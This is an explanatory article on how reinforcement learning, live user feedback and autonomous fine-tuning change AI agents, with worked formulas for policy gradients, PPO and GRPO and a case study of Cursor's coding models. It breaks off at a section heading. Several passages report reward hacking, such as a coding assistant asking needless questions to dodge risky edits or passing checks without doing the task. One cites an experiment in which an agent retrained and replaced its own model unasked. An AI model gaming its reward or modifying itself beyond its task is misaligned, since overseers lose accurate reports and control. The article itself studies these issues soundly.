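# Reinforcement learning, live feedback and autonomous fine-tuning in AI agents

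## What changes when an AI agent learns

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, software or machines and receives the results. Most agents today combine a large language model, which is a neural network that reads and writes text, with ordinary software that turns parts of the model's text into actions such as opening a file or running a program. An agent's behaviour can change because it reads different instructions, because it finds notes it saved earlier, or because somebody trains the network again. Reinforcement learning, live-feedback training and autonomous fine-tuning all change behaviour through training. For agents already in use, they raise the question of how well tests from before the release still describe the agent months later.

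### A coding assistant and its reward

A programmer asks a coding assistant to repair a function that fails a test. The assistant opens two files, rewrites eleven lines, runs the test, reads the output and reports back. The programmer then keeps the edit or undoes it.

A model's context is everything it reads before it answers, including the developer's standing instructions, the programmer's request, the files and the test output. The weights are the numbers inside the network, often many billions of them, and training means changing them. The weights define a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For the failing test, the policy might give a probability of 70% to editing the function, 20% to asking the programmer a question and 10% to editing the test instead. The software picks one action at random according to these probabilities, so the same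 request can lead to different edits even when the weights have not changed.

A reward is a number that scores an action or a whole attempt. Suppose the developer gives +1 for an edit the programmer keeps, −1 for an edit the programmer undoes, and 0 when the assistant makes no edit. Training then shifts the weights to increase the reward, making high-scoring actions more likely.

The scheme can reward the assistant for asking unnecessary questions. If the programmer would keep a given edit with probability *q*, then editing scores *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 on average, while asking a question scores 0. Whenever *q* is below one half, the assistant scores better by asking, even if the request was clear, so the developer gets fewer edits instead of better ones. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.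 It doesn't require ill will on the model's part. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes similar behavior in Composer, Cursor's coding model, which learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions.

Whether a programmer keeps an edit is a rough measure of the edit's quality. The programmer may undo good code because the plan changed, or keep bad code without reading it.

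### From pretraining to release

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) summarizes the usual lifecycle of a language model in four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large fixed collection. Fine-tuning follows, on narrower data with a narrower aim. One common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce responses that score higher under a model of human preferences. Another uses a verifiable reward, which a program computes with a check such as running a unit test or comparing the output with a known answer. A coding assistant can practise against such checks millions of times in simulated projects before customers use it.

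Fine-tuning used to be the small part of the work, but that is no longer always true. For Composer 1.5, Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pretrained model, and used more computing power after pretraining than pretraining had taken. Developers also do not need to do their own pretraining. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights from one point in training) of Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot.

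To freeze a model, the developer stops training and settles on one checkpoint. Testers examine that checkpoint, and its weights stay the same when customers then use it. Transformer's early 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn* points out that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on the weights. The developer may well save the compliment and train the next version on it, but that training happens on another copy, and the result reaches users only as a new release.

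An agent's behaviour can change even when its model is frozen. The context differs between requests, and the developer can rewrite the standing instructions or add a tool. A programmer who notices that the assistant has started writing longer comments therefore cannot conclude that anyone has retrained it. Behavioural drift is a change over time in how a released system handles the same request, whatever the cause.

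Developers have good reasons to freeze a model's weights. Neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities or habits when a network trains on something new, including refusals learned in safety training. A model that updated itself on every user reaction would also be easy to corrupt; in Transformer's example, hostile users teach it racism. Freezing also gives testers a fixed model to evaluate, since test results can become outdated if the model keeps training.

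When a model is frozen after training, its users have to deal with what it can't learn. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the hypothetical example of an assistant trained in January that knows nothing of a software library released in March, and that makes the same mistake in a team's code after a hundred corrections. Such failures frustrate users, which is why companies want to fix them.

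### Three methods that answer different questions

Reinforcement learning is a way of computing updates to a model. The model makes attempts, a reward scores them, and the update makes the better-scoring attempts more probable. The method does not specify where the attempts take place. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), the company gave its new model a longer reinforcement learning run than its predecessor, on a harder mix of tasks, and then released it under a new version number. A developer can do all of this without live users.

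Live-feedback training repeatedly updates a model's weights using data on how real users or the environment respond to the released system. It doesn't require reinforcement learning. For example, when programmers undo a coding assistant's edits and type better ones, the assistant's developer could train the model every night to predict the code they typed. This is supervised learning, which trains on examples and uses no reward.

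Training on user data is not necessarily live. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* reports that the model's training data included trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) from recorded interactions between developers and agents. Cursor and SpaceXAI trained the model on this data and then shipped it as one numbered release, so users' reactions to Grok 4.5 did not change it through that training run.

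Autonomous fine-tuning is further training in which the model chooses or writes the data, or starts the update. The training method may be conventional, and there may be no users. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent with a routine maintenance task fine-tuned and replaced the model that powered future copies of itself, though nobody had told it to train anything.

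A system can have any one of these alone or combine them. Cursor's work on Composer combined reinforcement learning with live feedback, but people at the company wrote the reward and set the tests that each new checkpoint had to pass, so it was not autonomous in the sense used here. An agent that collected its users' reactions, created a reward from them and started its own training run would combine all three.

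Keeping the terms apart also helps readers avoid drawing too much from an experiment. If a model learns to cheat on a simulated coding task, that is evidence about reinforcement learning with a faulty reward, but it doesn't show how often real users would notice the cheating and rate it down. Similarly, an experiment in which an agent retrains itself in a sealed laboratory is weak evidence about what it would learn from large numbers of customers.

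### Four levels of learning after release

An agent can store what it has learned in its weights or elsewhere. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues classify systems by where they store it. Their scheme starts with a frozen system and adds three levels of continual learning, their term for adaptation that continues after release. The table applies this scheme to the coding assistant.

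| Level | What changes | Example | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing; every request is independent | The assistant handles each request as if it were the first | There is nothing to undo |
| In-context | The context, within one session | The programmer asks for tabs instead of spaces, and gets tabs until the session closes | Opening a new session |
| Storage-based | A store of notes or files outside the model | The assistant saves the note "this team uses tabs" and reads it next week | Deleting or correcting the note |
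| Parameter-based | The weights, or other parameters of the system | Many programmers undo long edits, and an update makes long edits rarer | Restoring an earlier checkpoint, or training again |

When people call a released agent frozen, they usually mean only that its weights are fixed. Almost every agent still adapts in context, as an assistant does when it runs a test and reads the output before making its next edit.

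Pacchiardi and colleagues also define the scheme formally. Here *z* is the internal state of the system at a given turn of a given session, which can include the conversation so far, the stored notes and the weights. The system draws its answer to an input *x* from a probability distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*). After each turn, an update rule computes a new *z* from the input, the answer and any feedback. In a frozen system *z* keeps its starting value, so the distribution depends on *x* alone. At the other levels some part of *z* changes, so the same question can get a different distribution of answers on Friday than on Monday.

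The inputs also depend partly on earlier answers, since a programmer reacts to what the assistant just did and the assistant picks which tool to run next. So two teams that install the same release can have assistants that behave differently after some months of saved notes. Separate weight updates for each team could have the same effect. At the storage and parameter levels, a developer can let each copy learn separately or pool the learning in one central system. Pooling keeps the copies alike, but it also spreads one customer's bad lesson to everybody.

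The entries in the last column of the table require very different amounts of effort. Closing a session takes almost none. Deleting a note is easy once somebody has found the right one, but any code that the note influenced stays in the project. Weights are much harder to repair. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from them. Going back to an earlier checkpoint works if the developer saved one from before the trouble began, but it discards everything useful the model has learned since.

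Some systems fall between levels. Google's experimental Titans design, which Transformer describes, runs a small memory module beside the main model. During use, the module updates its own weights when it receives unexpected input, while the main model stays frozen.

Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude one-off fine-tuning by users and new versions from developers from the scheme, because neither is a continuous and automatic response to experience. For instance, customers of Google's Vertex AI platform can adapt a Gemini model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The customer decides when to do this and can restore the original behaviour by removing the extra weights.

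Composer is harder to classify. Each new checkpoint was in a sense a new version, and Cursor tested it before release. But Cursor updated Composer repeatedly in response to users' reactions, which puts it closer to the parameter-based level than to an ordinary release.

### Which released systems learn from use

The leading chatbots, and the agents that run on the same models, learn in context and through stored notes. Their developers do not describe them as changing weights from live use. Transformer reported in early 2026 that the weights of the most capable ("frontier") models are frozen once in service. When Anthropic's Claude seems to remember a user, it is looking up text in a separate database. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gave the same account in January 2026 and judged continual learning at scale to be some way off for such models. Learning from live use is older outside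 language models; social media feeds have long adjusted to their users in near real time.

New weights therefore arrive in discrete releases, which now come quickly. The newsletter Last Week in AI (2026) counted five new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in its issue of 30 September. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 on 21 September, with a new base model larger than that of Grok 4.6. For a programmer whose tools always load the latest version, such frequent releases might alter an assistant's behaviour as much as live training would. Unlike with live training, however, the model's developer chooses when each change happens, and users can identify it by name and date.

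Cursor is the documented exception. Around March 2026, Jackson and colleagues wrote that the company could deploy an improved Composer checkpoint as often as every five hours, using rewards based on users' reactions. They also wrote that Cursor had first used the technique on Tab, another of its models.

It is unclear whether that loop still runs. Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May and attributed its improvements to larger-scale training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods. In July, when Grok 4.5 appeared, *Model Drop* (2026), from the newsletter Handy AI, said the Composer line "appears to be dead", at least for now. On 30 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that Cursor had been renamed Grok Build and was keeping its agent harness, the software around the model. This doesn't rule out live training in Grok Build, but the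 five-hour figure is evidence about early 2026 and may not hold in December.

The new owner has also kept other companies' models in the product. OpenAI announced in August that it would withdraw its models, but by 3 December it had agreed with SpaceX to leave them in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). A programmer who finds that the assistant in Grok Build behaves differently this week may be talking to a different company's model. Even with a single model, outsiders have little evidence of whether it has changed, because developers disclose little about how often they update their models.

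## How reward changes an agent's choices, compared with pretraining and RLHF

Pretraining, RLHF and learning from outcomes each adjust a model's weights to raise or lower one number, the objective. In pretraining, the objective measures how well the model predicts other people's text. In RLHF, it measures how highly a preference model scores the model's answers, and in learning from outcomes, it measures how much reward the model's own attempts earn on average. All three methods update the weights in much the same way. Software computes the gradient, which shows how fast the objective would change if each weight increased slightly, and then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that improves it.

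### Predicting the next token

Suppose a text consists of the tokens *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ. Let *π* stand for the policy, so that *π*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) is the probability the model gives to token number *t* after reading the tokens before it. Pretraining lowers the next-token cross-entropy:

*L* = −(1/*n*) · Σₜ log *π*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here Σₜ is the sum over all positions in the text, and log is the natural logarithm. If the model gave a probability of 0.25 to the token that came next, that position adds 1.39 to the sum. At 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 1 it adds 0. The right answer at every position is the next token in the text, so nobody has to label anything.

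The pretraining formula doesn't measure whether text is good or whether an answer is helpful. The model is trained to predict the bugs in people's code along with everything else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a purely pretrained model that reads "What is the capital of France?" and continues with similar questions about Germany and Italy. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning on pairs of questions and answers. It uses the same cross-entropy but leaves the question's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to write answers.

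Pretraining affects how much a model can later gain from reward. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company continued pretraining Kimi K2.5, mostly on code, before using any reward. To test whether this helped, its researchers gave three copies of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of the same extra pretraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning runs. The copies that predicted code better also earned more reward afterwards. The test covered only three versions of one model, but the result fits how reinforcement learning works, because it can only make an action more likely if the model sometimes takes it.

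### A score learned from human choices

RLHF starts with people who read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Call this number *r*(*x*, *y*) for an answer *y* to a prompt *x*. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂:

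*P*(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = *σ*(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change them. The reward model is trained to minimize −log *σ*(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)), where *y*⁺ is the answer the person chose and *y*⁻ is the one they rejected.

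The language model then writes its own answers, and training raises this quantity:

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − *β* · KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀)

E[…] is the average over prompts and over the answers the model gives. The starting model, before this stage of training, is *π*₀. KL divergence measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of *π*₀, and the developer picks the number *β* to set the price of moving. For a given prompt,

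KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀) = Σ *π*(*y* | *x*) · log [*π*(*y* | *x*) / *π*₀(*y* | *x*)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Take a model that can give only two answers and starts at 50% each. If training moves it to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.02. At 90% and 10% it is 0.37, so large moves cost far more than small ones.

The penalty is there because the reward model is a stand-in for people, trained on a limited set of comparisons. If the language model drifts towards text unlike anything in that set, a high score may mean very little. The penalty also keeps some variety in the model's answers. If one of the two answers scores a point more than the other, training without a penalty would push the probability of the higher-scoring answer towards 100%. With *β* = 1 the best trade-off is 73%, and with *β* = 0.25 it is 98%.

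No one can add up every possible answer, so developers use answers the model has written to estimate the divergence between the two models. Many open-source programs use an estimate that is precise while the models are close but becomes extremely noisy as they move apart. For this reason, Cursor chose the plain logarithm of the probability ratio for Composer 2.

Christiano and colleagues used RLHF in 2017 to train agents on human comparisons of clips from Atari games. OpenAI's InstructGPT then set the pattern for chatbots, with instruction tuning, a reward model trained on comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. As Lambert points out, this is a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The model writes one answer and receives one score, and the next prompt comes from a fixed list regardless of the answer. By contrast, an agent's actions affect what it sees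 next, as when a file it edits determines what a test prints a minute later.

### The 25% threshold

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Often the best choice is to show nothing, since no model can know what the programmer is about to do. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how a reward can lead the model to this choice. They give 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for silence. If the programmer would accept with probability *p*, showing the suggestion earns on average

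0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

Showing nothing earns 0, so showing a suggestion raises the expected reward only when *p*, its probability of being accepted, is above 25%. To set the threshold at any other value *c*, the developer can give 1 − *c* for acceptance and −*c* for rejection. The hypothetical coding assistant that earned +1 for a kept edit and −1 for an undone one had a threshold of 50%. The developer therefore controls how readily the product makes suggestions by choosing the two rewards, and the model never has to output an acceptance probability.

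Another option is to leave the model unchanged and filter its output. GitHub Copilot did this in 2022, according to an analysis by Parth Thakkar that Jackson and colleagues cite. A small separate model scored each suggestion using eleven features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot hid suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself not to produce poor suggestions. Unlike the simplified example, Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

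### One step of the policy gradient

To learn from such rewards, the developer needs to know how a change in the weights would change the average reward. Let *s* be the situation, *a* an action and *R*(*s*, *a*) its reward. The average reward in that situation is

*J* = Σ *π*(*a* | *s*) · *R*(*s*, *a*),

added up over all possible actions. Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the weights. Only *π* depends on the weights, so ∇*J* = Σ ∇*π*(*a* | *s*) · *R*(*s*, *a*). A rule of calculus says that ∇*π* equals *π* · ∇log *π*, and putting this in gives the policy gradient:

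∇*J* = E[*R*(*s*, *a*) · ∇log *π*(*a* | *s*)]

The right-hand side is practical to estimate because it is an average over actions the policy itself takes. The developer lets the model act, records the rewards, and multiplies each one by ∇log *π*, the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. This doesn't require a formula for how programmers behave. The result also holds for long attempts, because how the environment responds to an action does not depend on the model's weights and so drops out of the gradient.

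Suppose the policy shows a suggestion with probability *σ*(*z*), and the logit *z* starts at 0, so the probability is 0.5. If the programmer would accept 40% of the time, showing the suggestion earns 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 on average. The average reward is then *J* = 0.15 · *σ*(*z*). The slope of *σ*(*z*) is *σ*(*z*)(1 − *σ*(*z*)), which is 0.25 at *z* = 0, so the gradient of *J* in the logit is 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375. One gradient step of size 1 moves the logit from 0 to 0.0375 and the probability of showing the suggestion from 0.5 to about 0.509.

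If the programmer would accept only 10% of the time, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of −0.15, the gradient is −0.0375, and the probability of showing it falls to about 0.491. One step barely changes what a user would see. At a 40% acceptance rate, raising the probability to 0.9 takes nearly ninety steps.

In real training, the 40% chance of acceptance is unknown, so the gradient has to be estimated from individual reactions. At a probability of 0.5, ∇log *π* is 0.5 for showing a suggestion and −0.5 for staying silent. An accepted suggestion therefore gives an estimate of 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, ten times the true gradient of 0.0375. A rejected one gives −0.125, which has the wrong sign, and silence gives 0. The estimates average out to the true gradient only over many requests. Cursor had enough requests for this, as Tab handled more than 400 million a day at the time.

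Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise. The baseline is an estimate of the policy's average reward in that situation, and the advantage *A* is the reward minus the baseline. In the example, the baseline is 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. Silence then has an advantage of −0.075 and gives an estimate of +0.0375, so even a request with no suggestion now pushes the policy in the right direction. The average estimate over all requests stays the same.

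A neural network uses the same weights to produce logits for Python and Rust, and for beginners and experts, so a training step that improves one case can shift many others. The calculation above shows which way a reward pushes a choice, but it can't predict how a whole product will behave after thousands of steps, so developers have to measure that.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the policy gradient beside supervised fine-tuning, and the formulas look strikingly alike:

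Supervised: *L* = −E[log *π*(*y* | *x*)], with *y* from fixed examples

Reinforcement learning: *L* = −E[*A*(*x*, *y*) · log *π*(*y* | *x*)], with *y* from the model itself

Supervised training behaves like reinforcement learning in which somebody else performs every action and every action has an advantage of 1, so it cannot mark an answer as bad. Reinforcement learning uses answers from the current version of the model, called on-policy data, and lowers the probability of those that scored worse than expected. In experiments by three researchers, training on the model's own outputs left it with a smaller KL divergence from its starting point, and this divergence predicted how much it forgot.

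### Clipping large updates

Collecting attempts is expensive, so developers usually want to take several steps on the same batch. Lambert puts the common practice at one to four. After the first step, however, the batch comes from a slightly older policy than the one in training. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the best-known algorithm from the early years of RLHF, keeps track of the gap with a ratio:

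*ρ* = (probability of the action under the current weights) / (probability when the model took it)

The ratio starts at 1. PPO then raises the average of

min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) · *A*).

The clip function leaves *ρ* unchanged if it is between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest end of that range. The min takes the smaller of the two values.

Suppose *ε* is 0.2 and the model showed a suggestion when its probability of doing so was 0.5. If the programmer accepted the suggestion, *A* is positive and training raises the probability. Once the probability passes 0.6, *ρ* is above 1.2 and the expression stops growing, so its gradient is zero and this example no longer raises the probability. If the programmer rejected the suggestion, the example lowers the probability until it drops below 0.4.

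Clipping works in only one direction. Suppose other examples in the batch raise the probability of the rejected suggestion to 0.65, so that *ρ* is 1.3. With *A* = −1, the unclipped value is −1.3 and the clipped value is −1.2. The min selects −1.3, so the example keeps pushing the probability back down. PPO also doesn't strictly limit how far a probability can move. Clipping stops an example from pushing the probability further once it leaves the clipping range, but other examples update the same weights and may still carry the probability past 0.6.

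PPO needs a baseline for every token, which normally comes from a value model. This is a second network, often as large as the model being trained, that predicts how much reward is still to come. It takes up a lot of memory, and its predictions can be wrong.

### Comparing attempts within a group

In 2024 DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no value model. The model attempts the same task several times, and the average reward across those attempts serves as the baseline. GRPO suits verifiable rewards particularly well. In Lambert's example, a model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, and a program extracts the final answer and awards 1 if it equals 77. Unit tests can be used the same way, with a reward of 1 for passing them all. This leaves no reward model to exploit, but code can pass the tests and still have faults they don't check for.

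Suppose the coding assistant tries four repairs, and the tests give rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. GRPO computes the advantage of attempt number *i* as

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation).

The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes every token of the two successful attempts more likely and every token of the two failures less likely, using the same kind of clipping as PPO.

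If all four attempts pass or all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the reward gives no direction in which to change the weights. For a task that the model solves with probability *p*, all four attempts get the same reward with probability *p*⁴ + (1 − *p*)⁴. That is 12.5% of groups when *p* is 50%, but about 81% when *p* is 95% or 5%. Developers therefore look for tasks that the model solves only some of the time, and Cursor gave Composer 2 more and more of the hard tasks as training went on.

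Nearly equal rewards cause a different problem. Suppose all four repairs pass, but one loses a hundredth of a point for being slightly long, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.99. The standard deviation is about 0.0043, and dividing by it produces advantages of +0.58 three times and −1.73 once. A trivial difference in length then affects training as strongly as the difference between working and broken code. Cursor left out the division for this reason, following a variant named Dr. GRPO. The drawback of leaving it out is that a developer may want rare successes to count for more. When only one attempt in eight solves a very hard task, that success gets an advantage of 2.65 with the division but 0.875 without it.

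### One attempt per situation

In live use, a programmer makes a request once and sees one answer. The developer could run three more attempts in a copy of the project and test them, but the programmer would never react to those. In a group of one, the mean reward equals that answer's reward, so the advantage is always zero. A product could show two answers side by side and ask the user to choose, but this gives the user more to read, and it can't work for an agent that has already changed a live database.

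Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, return to the value model to avoid this problem. Their method uses one attempt per prompt, and the value model predicts the reward that attempt should have earned. An inaccurate value model would spoil every update, so they update it twice for every policy update. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, their starting model solved 23.0% of the tasks. Training it with an improved form of GRPO raised this to 27.0%, while training it with their method raised it to 29.8%. Z.ai used the method to train its open model GLM-5.2.

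They also simulated a public whose taste changes. The model wrote short pieces in one of three styles, and another language model gave each piece a reward of 1 if it was good and in the currently favoured style, and 0 otherwise. The favoured style was first cute, then *chuunibyou* (a melodramatic style named after Japanese slang for teenage delusions of grandeur), and finally classical. The model switched styles soon after each change. A simpler version, whose baseline was the average of the last 128 rewards, lagged behind because that average still reflected the old taste.

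This result is encouraging for live training, but the experiment was easier than training on real users. The instructions listed the three available styles, so the model never had to discover a new behaviour, and the judge was more consistent than crowds of users are. Hou and colleagues say that adapting to real users would need stronger safeguards, monitoring and a privacy review.

### Exploration and delayed results

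A policy learns only about actions it tries. Suppose Tab has learned to show a certain kind of suggestion only 1% of the time, but programmers would now accept 40% of them. The gradient is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.15, or about 0.0015, which is 25 times smaller than at a probability of 0.5, so the policy could take a very long time to start showing these suggestions more often. Trying unlikely actions on purpose is called exploration, and language models do some of it by default because software picks their tokens at random. A bad experiment in a simulator only uses computing time, while in live use a person sees the bad suggestion.

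Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to what a model could already do. Several studies argue that it mostly makes the model more likely to produce solutions it would sometimes have found anyway, at the expense of variety. If so, average results should improve while the best of many attempts stays about the same. Cursor found that both improved throughout Composer 2's training, and concluded that training had expanded the set of correct solutions the model could reach. This suggests that the trade-off isn't inevitable, but it may still be common, since the result comes from the company's own tests on one model.

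Agents also face the problem of credit. A coding assistant may take a hundred actions before the tests run, and the final reward doesn't reveal which of them mattered. The traditional approach adds up all the reward that follows an action, with a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γr*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

With a discount factor *γ* of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 35% of its value. RLHF normally sets *γ* to 1 because the score applies to the whole answer, and there is no reason to count its first words for less. Lambert suggests that discounting may become relevant again for agents, whose steps are separate decisions.

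The simplest solution is to give every token the same credit. Composer 2 sometimes works for so long that it has to summarize its progress and continue from the summary. Cursor applies the final reward to everything the model wrote, including the summaries. Summaries that drop a vital detail tend to lead to failure, so they become less likely over many attempts. But good steps in a failed attempt also become less likely, and only large numbers of attempts correct for this.

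A value model can be more selective. Suppose it predicts a reward of 0.4 before the assistant opens a file and 0.7 when the assistant starts its next action. Opening the file then gets a credit of about +0.3, whether or not the tests eventually pass. Hou and colleagues compute this difference from the last token of one action to the first token of the next, skipping the tool's output because the model didn't write it. They also tried two versions that give one value to each whole step instead of each token. After 400 training steps, the per-token version scored 66.8% on a hard mathematics test, and the better per-step version scored 62.8%.

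A reward can't reflect consequences that appear after it is assigned. If a programmer keeps an agent's edit today and finds a bug in it next month, training has already counted the edit as a success. Developers can wait longer before scoring edits, but the data will then be older when the model trains on it.

### Why data goes stale

The policy gradient is an average over the actions of the current policy. Once an update changes the policy, the recorded actions come from the old policy and are off-policy data. Jackson and colleagues give this as the reason Cursor had to send new Tab checkpoints to users so often. Rolling out a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours, enough time for roughly 25 to 33 million requests at a rate of 400 million a day. A company that trains on live reactions this way has to keep changing the model its customers use, because only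 the new version can produce the data for the next update.

Developers can make some use of older data by reweighting it, which is called importance sampling. If the old policy showed a suggestion with probability 0.5 and the new one does so with probability 0.6, each recorded suggestion counts 1.2 times and each recorded silence 0.8 times. This works while the policies are similar. If the probability has gone from 0.01 to 0.5, each recorded suggestion counts fifty times, and a few lucky acceptances can dominate the update. If the old policy never took an action, reweighting can't be used to estimate how users would have reacted to it. Reweighting also corrects only for changes in the model, not for changes in programmers' habits since the data was collected.

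Training in simulators has the same problem for a different reason. Agents' attempts, called rollouts, take much longer than updates. In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model on software tasks, *PEARL* (2026) found that rollouts took up 81.8% of the total time, even with four times as many processors as training. Waiting for the slowest rollout would leave expensive hardware idle, so many companies run rollouts and updates at the same time and accept that some rollouts come from weights that are a few updates old.

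Cursor tries to keep Composer 2's data as fresh as possible by replacing the weights in the middle of an attempt, so a long coding session may begin with one version of the model and end with another. Hou and colleagues accept some stale data, but in their coding runs they ignored every token whose probability had fallen below a fifth of its original value or risen above four times that value. Their ordinary GRPO runs collapsed after about 160 steps, while runs with this filter stayed stable for around a thousand. Two programs with identical weights can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token because of differences in rounding and hardware. Perfectly on-policy data therefore doesn't exist in practice, and most of today's results come from training on data that is close enough.

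### How developers train agents in 2026

The first well-known models to rely heavily on verifiable rewards were OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 and DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. The term comes from Tülu 3, an open project that Lambert worked on. Tülu 3 used these rewards only in a small final stage of about 10,000 prompts, after instruction tuning and preference training. The verifiable-reward stage has since grown enormously, but it hasn't replaced the other stages.

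Lambert describes a recipe that became popular with coding agents. Developers start with general supervised fine-tuning, then use large amounts of reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics or software, and finally merge the specialists into one model through on-policy distillation. The student model generates its own answers, and training compares the probability it gave each token with the probability the specialist would have given. The student therefore gets a correction at every token, as in pretraining, but on text it wrote itself, as in reinforcement learning. In a variant called self-distillation, a model serves as its own teacher. Kimi K3 had nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten each. Recipes still vary widely. GLM-5, for instance, goes through three stages of reinforcement learning before distillation.

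Composer 2 is a well-documented example of an agent for a single purpose. Cursor trains it on groups of attempts in simulated sessions with the same tools as the real product, and never uses a prompt twice. Correct code is only part of the reward. There are also rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for faults such as starting a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. A further penalty for effort grows more and more slowly, following the formula

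*C*(*x*) = [(1 + *kx*)¹⁻ᑫ − 1] / [*k*(1 − *q*)].

Here *x* combines the tokens, tool calls and turns the model has used, while *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. With *k* = 1 and *q* = ½, an effort of 3 brings a penalty of 2 points and an effort of 99 a penalty of 18, so 33 times the effort brings only nine times the penalty. This encourages quick answers to easy requests without penalizing long work on hard ones too heavily. During training the company still had to add rewards when it saw new habits, such as long passages of reasoning in code comments.

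The largest companies reveal less about their training. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes pretraining on web text, other datasets and text from other models. Further training brings the model's behaviour closer to the values in Claude's constitution, the company's document on how Claude should act. Crowd workers still choose between answers, and the card has a section on reward hacking in reinforcement learning environments, which suggests that human preferences and task rewards both play a part. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. In the model's system card, OpenAI says its alignment improvements range from the make-up of the pretraining data to how attempts are graded during reinforcement learning.

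The table compares the methods by where their signal comes from and how they tend to go wrong. Cursor Tab is the example for live feedback.

| Method | Source of the signal | Whose behaviour training imitates or scores | When updates happen | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The next token in a fixed collection of text | Imitates whoever wrote the text | Before release | The model copies errors, or continues a question instead of answering it |
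| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | Imitates the people or models that wrote the examples | Usually before release | The model loses earlier abilities when the examples differ greatly from its own outputs |
| RLHF | A reward model that has learned from human comparisons | Scores the model's own answers | Usually before release, in one or more rounds | Answers please the reward model more than they please people |
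| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | A unit test, known answer or other check | Scores the model's own attempts, often in groups | Usually before release, in simulated tasks | The model passes the check without doing the task, or gets equal rewards and learns nothing |
| On-policy distillation | A teacher model's probability for each token | Scores the student's own answers against the teacher | Usually before release, often as the last stage | The student takes over the teacher's mistakes |
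| Live-feedback reinforcement learning | Users who accept or reject what the system does | Scores the released model's own actions, one attempt per situation | After release, every 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab | The model chases quick reactions that are a poor guide to quality, or trains on stale data |

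## What theory predicts when an agent shapes its own training data

When a company trains an agent on reactions to its released version, the agent's behaviour affects the data it will learn from. Each new version of a coding assistant makes different suggestions to programmers whose habits the old version may have changed. Markets also respond, as when petrol stations' pricing software reacts to a rival's prices. Most theory about this loop comes from work on forecasts and recommendations, and its proofs concern systems much simpler than a language-model agent.

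### When repeated retraining settles

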